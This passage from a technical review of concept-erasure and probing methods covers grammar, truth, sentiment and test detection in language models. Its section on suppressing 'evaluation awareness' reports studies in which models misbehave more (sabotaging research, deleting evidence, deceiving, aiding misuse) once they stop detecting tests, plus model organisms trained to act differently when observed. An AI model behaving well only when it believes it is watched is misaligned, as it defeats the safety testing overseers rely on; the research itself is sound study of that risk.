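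Gender also affected which adjectives RoBERTa predicted, as well as their endings. *Hermosa* or *hermoso* ("beautiful") was more probable with feminine nouns, and *racional* ("rational") with masculine ones. But changing *programador* to *programadora* changes the gender of the programmer as well as the noun, so the preference may come from a stereotype about people rather than from grammar.

Nouns for objects would separate grammatical gender from social gender, but they cannot switch gender. *Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so changing the gender means changing the word. Some relevant evidence comes from text rather than from models. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) examined nouns for inanimate things in German, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Hebrew Wikipedia text, and found that their gender correlates with the adjectives that describe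 them. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which presents the same analysis, the correlation nearly disappears after controlling for the nouns' meaning. A model trained on such text would need the gender of *puente* to choose between *el* and *la*, but the gender would be of little help in choosing between "strong" and "beautiful".

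## Does model behavior depend on encoded truth, sentiment or signs of being tested?

Model behavior can depend on all three, but the evidence is strongest for sentiment. Removing one sentiment direction from a Pythia model eliminated about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Most experiments on truth add a direction to the hidden states instead of removing one, so they show that the direction can change a model's answers, but not that the model needs it. Researchers study signs of being tested by pushing hidden states away from directions linked to tests. Bad behavior then tends to rise modestly or not at all, and it is hard to tell whether the edit changed only what they intended.

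### Why these concepts are harder to test than grammar

Truth is harder to label consistently than grammatical number, because whether a statement counts as true depends on the definition. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a statement as truthful if it agrees with either world knowledge or its context, so a claim about a fictional world can be truthful without being factual. Lying is also narrower than saying something untrue, because a liar has to know the right answer. An eraser fitted to one of these distinctions may leave the others in place.

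Truth tends to correlate with other properties, even when everyone agrees on the labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and the probability LLaMA-2 70B assigned to them. For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95. Inserting "not" makes the correlations negative (−0.63 and −0.89), because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that separates true from false statements about cities could therefore encode probability, or how closely two names are associated. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

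A model may encode something like truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. A direction learned this way might track the reliability of the surrounding text as much as the truth of a single claim.

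Of truth, sentiment and signs of being tested, sentiment is the easiest to label because people can rate whether a review is positive. Signs of being tested are the hardest. Researchers can mark the prompts that mention a test, but hidden states may also respond to anything artificial, fictional or suspicious in a scenario.

### Adding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first used activation patching to find which hidden states affected whether a model labeled a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They copied in hidden states, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The states that changed the label formed three groups. One was at the city's name, another was at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the third was at the end of the statement,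 on its last word and the period. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this last group encoded whether the statement was true.

They then looked for a direction in these states that separated true statements from false ones. Their preferred method subtracts the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives the direction that mean projection removes. They also trained ordinary linear probes.

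The directions transferred well between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. But in the 13B model, the vector that led from false to true for "larger than" statements led from true to false for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the false-to-true directions for the two sets were aligned.

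For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark added the vector to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled it so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. The test statements were Spanish translations, while the vectors came from other data. The effect is the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8.

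These are the results for the vectors based on averages:

| Source of the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
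| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Most of these effects are large. Linear probes classified the test statements about as well, but the directions they found usually had less effect. In the 13B model, the probe trained on statements about cities with and without "not" had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

The vector in the last row of the table weakens the case that the edits act on truth. It came from text that makes no factual claims, and it separates probable endings from improbable ones. A probe trained on the same text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the vector was about as good as most of the truth vectors at making the model treat false statements as true. Truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish translations, so changing either could change the label. Negated statements would be a better test because they separate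 the two. But probability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the 70B model this vector was much worse than the others at making true statements look false.

The task also required the model to label statements as true or false. A direction that controls these labels might not affect what the model writes when it isn't asked to judge truth.

### One truth direction or many?

Later studies disagreed about whether a model has one general truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both, as well as directions that only some kinds of statement share. They used statements that were true or false by definition, as fact, in logic, in fiction or in ethics, along with two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the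 other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

In Llama-3.3 70B, probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others but scored barely above chance on the two kinds of lying (about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A single probe trained on all the data worked on both truth and lying, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

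To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues used INLP in two stages:

1. Run INLP on all kinds of statement together. The directions found are general.
2. With the general directions gone, run INLP on one kind of statement at a time. The directions found now are specific to that kind.

Between these stages, they also removed directions that only some kinds of statement shared. The accuracy of the first general direction alone ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about insider trading. Each specific direction was accurate on its own kind of statement and close to chance on the rest.

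Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth and trained new probes on what was left. Each probe for another kind still classified statements of that kind perfectly, but now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that different kinds of truth share some directions but not all.

These erasures were evaluated with probes, so they show what the model encodes but not whether the model uses it. To test behavior, Ying and colleagues added directions to a smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B, as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions widened this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

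Ying and colleagues conclude that the model uses the specific directions and may not use the general one, but the effects are too small to support this strongly. They amount to raising the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5% and lowering them by about 7%, and they mostly changed the model's confidence, not its answer. Ying and colleagues also point out that the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. That could explain why the general direction did harm here.

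### What does removing truth do?

Very few experiments have erased truth from a model's activations and then measured its behavior. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), researchers gave a Llama model true-false questions and told it to answer honestly or to lie. They then applied a version of LEACE that uses the correct labels of the test statements to remove as much linear information about truth as possible. Erasing truth from five layers at a time noticeably changed accuracy for only a few sets of layers, chiefly layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. However, the edit did not remove truth from every token position, so the lack of effect at most layers is weak evidence that those layers do not matter.

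Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2 is better evidence that a model relies on something a truth probe finds. But they chose which features to remove partly by how sensitive the answer was to them, so it is not surprising that removing them flipped many answers.

The evidence from removal thus consists of these two experiments. Marks and Tegmark found the strongest effects by adding and subtracting a vector.

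### Removing a sentiment direction

A direct removal test for sentiment showed a clear effect. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction using short template reviews that described a film as, for example, "incredible" or "horrible". They tried five methods, including a difference of averages and a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, all five gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

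The removal test used distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction by its effect on the model. It takes pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, swaps the parts of their hidden states that lie along a candidate direction, and adjusts that direction until the swap changes the output as much as possible. The resulting direction also worked on real film reviews with human labels, where swapping along it flipped 53.5% of Pythia 1.4B's judgments, compared with 17.4% for the difference of averages and 0.6% for a random direction.

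Tigges and colleagues then removed the direction from Pythia 2.8B at every layer. They used only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy before the edit was 100%. The last column shows how much the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong labels shrank.

| Edit | Accuracy | Fall in score difference |
|---|---|---|
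| Sentiment direction removed from every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed from commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole comma vectors replaced with their average | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions removed from every token | over 99% | under 1% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only from commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy, which is nearly half of the 38-point drop.

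A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied information about sentiment there from nearby words. Replacing the entire comma vector hurt performance about as much as removing only the sentiment direction, which suggests that nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lies along that direction.

A second experiment used stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them felt about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues patched in hidden states from a story with the feelings reversed, while keeping the model's attention fixed. Patching only the commas reduced the score difference by 37%, and patching only the words before them reduced it by 38%. Punctuation mattered more, relative to the words before it, when more text came after it. When a period followed each statement of preference, patching the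 period had 0.29 times as much effect as patching the words before it. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after the statement, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Distributed alignment search selects a direction for its effect on the output, so that direction might encode the coming answer, "positive" or "negative", instead of the sentiment of the review. The comma results make this less likely, because the model processes the commas in the review before it reaches the words that ask for a label. The random control is weaker evidence, as it usually is for an edit this small. The model still scored 62%, so some information about sentiment probably survived the edit.

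### Suppressing signs of a test

Developers test models before release, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass without being safe. Researchers call detecting a test "evaluation awareness". It is verbalized if the model mentions the test in its output, and unverbalized if only the hidden states show it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its public report on the model's safety tests, describes an attempt to suppress evaluation awareness. For a vector v linked to tests, the edit was

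h′ = h − αv,

applied at every token. Unlike erasure, this edit subtracts the same amount from every state, so it can push a state past neutral toward "this is real".

Anthropic tried 14 vectors. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. The tests gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. This table gives the results of three of them:

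| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before the edit | Misaligned responses, before | Misaligned responses, after the most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, all 14 edits made the model mention tests less often, but most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to only 1 to 5%. Edits using ten random autoencoder features of the same size as the chosen ones reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase. This control is less suited to the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their sizes varied. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved without any edit on about 11% of the invented scenarios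 and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same edits, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training, but the model also became better behaved for other reasons.

Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered in the unedited model. It ran the earlier version ten times on each invented scenario and looked only at responses that did not mention a test. Together, four of the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. This supports the idea that the model normally uses them, but also suggests that they explain little of its behavior.

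Later Claude models gave broadly similar results. In a system card from April 2026, Anthropic reports suppressing three vectors in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The vectors encoded whether a prompt described a test, whether someone was monitoring the output, and whether an agent behaved differently when observed. As a control, the researchers used vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who asked for help with something harmful. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, the same kind of edit raised deception more than it had in earlier models. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its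 internal representations, though with only modest effects on behavior so far.

### Did the edit suppress awareness or something else?

A rise in bad behavior after such an edit does not show that the model had been behaving better because it recognized the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a vector may overlap with directions that directly control safe behavior. Subtracting it would then change both evaluation awareness and behavior, even if neither affected the other. Anthropic considered this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 and judged it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seemed to concern ethics.

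That argument is weakest for "fake or suspicious content", which was one of the most effective features in longer simulated conversations. A model needs to detect suspicious content to recognize a scam or a criminal request, whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic raised a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing evaluation awareness made that model cooperate somewhat more with misuse. This could mean that the model would be less safe in real use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test is part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

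Vectors for other concepts also appear to affect evaluation awareness. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), adding sycophancy-related features to the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b raised evaluation awareness about as much as adding scheming-related features did.

Researchers can test the method on models they have trained to behave differently in tests, because then they know that the dependence exists. Hua describes training several such models in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports that pushing the hidden states of one of them toward "deployment" made it behave more as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was being tested. This shows that the method can detect a dependence, but not that Claude has one.

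The edits may also be too weak or too narrow. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker whenever it detected a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset, while the best edits to the hidden states reduced it less. Stronger edits can cause other problems. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), adding a test direction made Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models mention tests more often, but adding or subtracting a large amount of it could degrade their output.

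Null results in these experiments are hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness did not make either of two models favor its own survival more. If the models had been hiding such a bias during tests, it should have increased. But the researchers could not edit Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness in the study (42.6%) and a low rate of self-preservation (12.7%). They therefore could not tell whether it behaved well only because it recognized the test.

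## What if the concept is correlated with something else the model uses?

If the concept is correlated with something else the model uses, an erasure experiment can give a false positive, in which the model seems to use the concept but uses only the correlated property. Linear erasure makes this error hard to avoid, because removing all linear information about a concept means changing every part of the hidden state that correlates with it. The random-direction control does not catch the error, and the gold-label control can make the false result look more convincing. The best protection is to fit the eraser to data without the correlation, but that requires knowing what the correlated property is.

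### A false positive with two coordinates

Suppose Z is +1 if a noun is a subject and −1 if it is an object, and subjects and objects are equally common. The hidden state has two coordinates. The first, x₁, equals Z. The second, x₂, is +1 if the noun comes before its verb and −1 if it comes after. English subjects usually come first, so let x₂ equal Z 90% of the time. The model uses only x₂, so it relies on word order and not on grammatical role.

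The average of x₂Z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the covariance of x₂ with Z. To erase Z, LEACE subtracts x₁ from the first coordinate and 0.8x₁ from the second, leaving (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁). Mean projection instead removes the direction (1, 0.8), along which the averages for subjects and objects differ. This table shows what happens to x₂, the only number the model reads:

| Noun | Share of nouns | x₂ before | After LEACE | After mean projection |
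|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject before verb | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Subject after verb | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | −1.10 |
| Object after verb | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Object before verb | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.10 |

In the usual cases (90% of the data), the model's input shrinks from 1 to 0.2 or 0.12. Suppose the model uses a logistic function of x₂ to predict whether the verb is still to come, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 before the edit. After LEACE, that probability is 0.61 in the usual cases and 0.98 in the exceptions, and the average loss rises from 0.11 to 0.45. The top prediction stays the same here because x₂ never changes sign. In a real model, noise in the coordinates would change the sign of many values this close to zero, so accuracy would fall too.

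An experimenter would conclude that the model relies on grammatical role, although it never reads x₁. The random-direction control would not reveal the error, because erasing a random direction would barely change x₂.

The eraser is working correctly. *LEACE* proves that complete linear erasure requires equal class means, so x₂ must have zero covariance with Z. If an eraser left x₂ unchanged, a probe could still use it to predict grammatical role with 90% accuracy.

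### Why probes pick up correlated features

INLP can also remove features that are only correlated with the concept, because it removes whatever its probes use, and a probe may use a correlated feature even when it doesn't need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for a case that should favor the probe. In that case, one part of the hidden state encodes the concept, a separate part encodes whatever the model needs for its task, and the first part alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

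Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The linear support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used for INLP use the same principle. If the task features also separate the two classes among the examples nearest the boundary, the probe will give those features some weight.

Suppose each hidden state is (p, m), where p encodes the concept and m encodes the task. Examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), equally often, and examples without it lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), equally often. A probe that uses only p and a probe that weights p and m equally both classify every example correctly. The nearest examples are 1 unit from the first probe's boundary and about 1.41 units from the second's, so max-margin training produces the probe that uses both.

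INLP then projects out the mixed direction, which moves (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (3, −1) to (2, −2). The task feature m goes from 1 to 0 in the first state and from −1 to −2 in the second. Its values now depend on the concept, since m is 0 or −2 when the concept is present and 0 or 2 when it is absent. A model that reads only m therefore responds to the concept after the edit, although it did not before.

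In this example, m has no overall correlation with the concept, since it is positive half the time in each class. It matches the concept only near the boundary. Mean projection and LEACE depend on averages, so they would leave m unchanged. The distortion therefore affects only erasers built from probes, whereas the false positive about word order affects any eraser that removes all the linear information.

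Kumar and colleagues also proved that later rounds of INLP cannot undo the damage from the first. Each further projection normally shrinks the hidden states, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

They tested these predictions on four classification tasks, each paired with a concept that the classifier was not supposed to use:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
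| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

To get a "clean" classifier, they trained it only on examples with the same value of the concept, such as sentences without negation, so it could not learn to use the concept. They then froze the classifier and ran 20 rounds of INLP on its hidden states. They varied how often the task label matched the concept label in the INLP data, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%.

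A good eraser should not have affected a clean classifier. On the synthetic text, though, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every degree of correlation, including none, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever there was any correlation, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP earlier can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start. Kumar and colleagues measured this on the synthetic text by changing a sentence's length and checking how much the classifier's prediction moved. When the labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

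### Do these results undermine amnesic probing?

Kumar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing would wrongly suggest that each clean classifier used the concept. They leave the random-direction control out of their description of the method, but it probably would not have helped, since removing 20 random directions is unlikely to remove much of what the classifier needs.

The number of erasure rounds is a better reason for caution. Elazar and colleagues' stopping rule may end INLP well before the 20th round, so the complete collapse in Kumar and colleagues' experiments may exaggerate the damage in a typical study. The theorem still applies because the first round is enough to mix the concept with the task features.

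Ravfogel, who led the development of INLP, accepts that such failures are possible, but replies that the method works well in practice and that its developers had already acknowledged it was correlational. In the original paper on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues did warn that their probes could rely on any feature that happens to correlate with the label, and that readers should treat the removed information as only an approximation of the concept. This is a fair defense of the researchers, but it does not make the results easier to interpret. The warning also applies to the paper's own conclusions about part-of-speech and dependency labels.

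In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) object that earlier critics tested whether erasure stops a model from being fine-tuned to use a concept, while amnesic probing tests what an existing model already uses. They also point out that the critics studied only linear removal, so the results may not extend to nonlinear edits or to edits that change a concept's value.

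The point about fine-tuning is only partly right. Kumar and colleagues did fine-tune their language model on the three real datasets before erasing anything, and a model trained for a single yes-or-no decision may store information differently from one that predicts words. But in their main experiments, they kept the classifier frozen during the erasure, as amnesic probing does. For the synthetic text, they used fixed word vectors without fine-tuning. The word-order example also doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

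Canby and colleagues' experiment suggests that the problem also occurs in BERT without fine-tuning. They used INLP to erase the subject's number from the masked verb's hidden state, then checked whether the edit had also changed information about the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They left the natural correlation between the two nouns in the data for INLP, but removed it from the data for the probes that measured the result. In the last layer, INLP's selectivity was 0.78 at its most reliable setting, where 1 would mean that the edit did not affect the other noun's number. This side effect was much smaller than the collapse of the clean classifiers.

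### Measuring information without the correlation

Correlation also makes it hard to judge whether an eraser has worked. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy language in which the verb "go" appears only in the singular ("goes", 70% of the time) and "walk" only in the plural (30%). One coordinate of the hidden state encodes number, and the other encodes which verb it is. An eraser that sets the number coordinate to zero has worked correctly.

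Yet the other coordinate still reveals number perfectly, because knowing the verb is enough to know whether it is singular. The remaining information is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

which is all the information about number that there was to begin with. By this measure, the correct erasure achieved nothing. Bringing the figure to zero would require erasing the identity of the verb as well, which would leave the hidden state empty.

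Guerner and colleagues' remedy is to treat the two parts of the hidden state as independent when measuring information, even though they are not independent in real text. The procedure works as follows:

1. Split each hidden state into its component in the concept directions and the remainder.
2. Combine the remainder from one context with concept components drawn at random from other contexts.
3. Compute the model's word probabilities for these combinations and average them for each remainder.
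4. Measure how much the remainder still tells us about whether the predicted word is singular or plural.

In the toy language, the remainders for "go" and "walk" now each receive a singular component 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time. The verb no longer predicts number, so the remaining information is zero, as it should be. This measure also has the advantage of not depending on a probe, because it uses the model's own predictions.

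The erasure ratio is 1 minus the share of the original information left in the remainder, so a ratio of 1 means complete erasure. Guerner and colleagues calculated it for LEACE both with independent parts and in the ordinary way, which leaves the correlation in. They also measured the share of the original information that the erased direction carries by itself.

| Concept and model | Erasure ratio, independent parts | Erasure ratio, ordinary | Share carried by erased direction |
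|---|---|---|---|
| English verb number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| English verb number, Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| French gender, small French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The erasure ratio averaged 0.64 across all models and concepts, which also included opinions about restaurants' food, service, noise and ambiance. For grammatical number in GPT-2, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.78 when the parts were independent, so some of the information LEACE seemed to have missed was only a correlation. In Llama 2, correlation made almost no difference.

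Even with the correlation removed, 22 to 24 percent of the information about number remained. Guerner and colleagues could not determine why. Correlations in the data may have caused LEACE to find a slightly wrong direction, or the models may encode part of the information nonlinearly. They attribute the poorer result for French gender to the model, which was smaller and trained on less text than the English ones. Smaller English versions of GPT-2 also did worse on number.

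A behavioral test supports the results for number. When the researchers replaced the number component with one from a context of the opposite number, both English models usually switched to the corresponding verb form, almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one. For French gender, erasure barely reduced accuracy, and replacement did not work well either. Given the low erasure ratio, this experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the French model uses gender.

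Guerner and colleagues' method evaluates erasers better but does not improve the erasers themselves. They fitted LEACE to data that contained the correlations, because optimizing their own measure would take too much computation. The measure also concerns the concept's value in the next word. This suits verb number, which the next word often expresses, but the measure would be harder to apply to a concept like grammatical role. Mixing components from different contexts also creates hidden states that the model might never produce, and that alone could affect the predictions.

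### What the gold-label control can rule out

The gold-label control does not detect the false positive in the word-order example. LEACE changed x₂ to x₂ − 0.8Z, so the output layer can learn during the extra training to restore x₂ exactly by adding the label back with a weight of 0.8. Performance then recovers completely, and the experimenter takes this as evidence that the damage came from losing grammatical role.

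The control can still show that an eraser removed something the labels cannot restore, as it did when INLP erased dependency labels from BERT. But the full recovery for coarse part of speech could mean either that BERT uses part of speech or that it uses something correlated with part of speech that the labels helped to reconstruct.

The gold-label control also cannot show which eraser did less collateral damage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two erasers remove the same directions and differ only in where they move the hidden states, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE and mean projection are two such erasers. Because the control retrains the output layer, it should in principle give the same result for both, even if one harmed the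 frozen model much more.

### What balanced data can rule out

In the example, balancing the data works if it breaks the correlation between word order and grammatical role. Suppose the experimenter fits LEACE to sentences in which half of the subjects and half of the objects come before the verb. Word order then has zero covariance with grammatical role, so LEACE removes x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The model's output does not change, and the experimenter correctly concludes that the model does not use grammatical role. The relative-clause experiment on BERT balanced vocabulary in the same way.

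Equal numbers of subjects and objects are not enough, since the original example already had that. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes trained on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. It showed this by comparing each probe's direction with that of a second probe, trained to detect features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it.

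An experimenter can balance a dataset only for properties that someone has thought of and labeled. If subjects are animate more often than objects are, an eraser trained on a dataset balanced for word order could still remove animacy. Some correlations, such as the one between the determiner label and a handful of words, are impossible to break. The example with p and m and the collapse on uncorrelated synthetic text both suggest that even perfect balance may not be enough with INLP.

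An eraser fitted on balanced data can also appear to fail the usual check for complete removal. On ordinary text, a newly trained probe could still use word order to predict grammatical role 90% of the time. The check needs balanced data too, which is why Canby and colleagues removed the correlation before training the probes they used to evaluate their edits.

### What narrower erasers can rule out

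A narrower eraser avoids unnecessary damage. For example, LEACE does less harm than SAL when researchers scrub part of speech, although both remove all the linear information. But a narrower eraser still has to change every coordinate that correlates with the concept. In the word-order example, LEACE shrinks the model's input to 0.2 and mean projection shrinks it to 0.12, so LEACE makes a slightly smaller error of the same kind.

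Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE to erase a concept while protecting a chosen property. Like LEACE, it removes all covariance between the hidden states and the concept, but it also leaves the hidden states' covariance with the protected property unchanged. Among the linear edits that do both, SPLICE changes the hidden states least.

They tested SPLICE on the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". The aim was to remove stereotypes about who does a job, while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The researchers estimated how much a one-unit increase in each profession's stereotype score or factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect. All the erasers reduced the factor for stereotypes from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. They differed in what they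 did to the factor for factual gender:

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SAL and LEACE made all three models rely less on factual gender, although they were used to erase stereotypes. An experimenter could easily mistake some of this damage for an effect of erasing the stereotypes. SPLICE also changed the models' reliance on factual gender, increasing it by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and reducing it by almost a third in Llama 3.

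The example with word order shows how this can happen. If SPLICE erases grammatical role and protects word order, it changes x₂ to (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.36. In the usual cases, the model's input is 0.56, closer to the original value of 1 than with LEACE. But in the exceptions, it moves from −1 to −5 or from 1 to 5. SPLICE preserves the covariance but changes the individual values, and a frozen model responds to those. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the hidden states and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

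Protecting a property also requires assuming that it is not part of the concept. If a model infers grammatical role partly from word order, an eraser that protects word order may leave behind some of the information the experiment was meant to remove.

### Using the exceptions

The cases in which a suspected correlated property disagrees with the concept are especially useful. In the example, a model that read x₁ would receive 0 for every noun after LEACE, so it would lose confidence on all of them. The model that reads x₂ loses confidence in the usual cases but becomes more confident in the exceptions, where its input grows from 1 to 1.8 in size. Averaging over all the nouns hides this difference, so it is better to report the usual cases and the exceptions separately.

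Kumar and colleagues use exceptions to test a classifier without erasing anything. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the correlation and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. A score near 0 means that the classifier does about as well as one that never learned to use the concept. If an erasure experiment indicates heavy reliance on the concept but the spuriousness score is near 0, the erasure result is probably a false positive.

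Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept, as they did with INLP. Any effect on that classifier must be a side effect of the edit. An eraser that passes this test may still be more harmful in a language model, where nobody knows beforehand which concepts the model uses.

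## Do erasure estimates match the effect of changing the text?

Erasure estimates only roughly match the effect of changing the text. In the main comparisons, INLP's estimates sometimes had the right direction but the wrong size, and LEACE's were no better. A simple method that compares similar texts, without using the model's internals, was usually closer. These results are evidence against using erasure to predict how a model will respond to a different text. They are weaker evidence about whether erasure can show that a model uses an internal representation.

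### Defining the effect and the error

Suppose someone rewrites a restaurant review so that it criticizes the food instead of praising it, and changes nothing else. Let x be the original review, x′ the rewritten one, and M(x) the list of probabilities a model gives to the possible ratings. The effect of the change is

M(x′) − M(x).

Anyone who can run the model on both the original and the changed text can calculate the actual effect of the change, so this effect can serve as a reference value for other methods. An erasure experiment estimates the same effect from the original text alone, by measuring how the model's output changes after erasure. The error is the distance between the estimated and actual effects, averaged over many pairs of texts.

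Suppose the model gives the original review probabilities of 0.1 for negative, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for positive, and the rewritten one 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The effect is (0.4, 0.1, −0.5). If erasure changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55, the estimated effect is (0.1, 0.05, −0.15). Researchers measure the error in three ways:

- **Cosine distance** compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0.01 here, so the direction is almost perfect.
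- **Norm difference** compares only their sizes. The true effect has length 0.65 and the estimate 0.19, a difference of 0.46.
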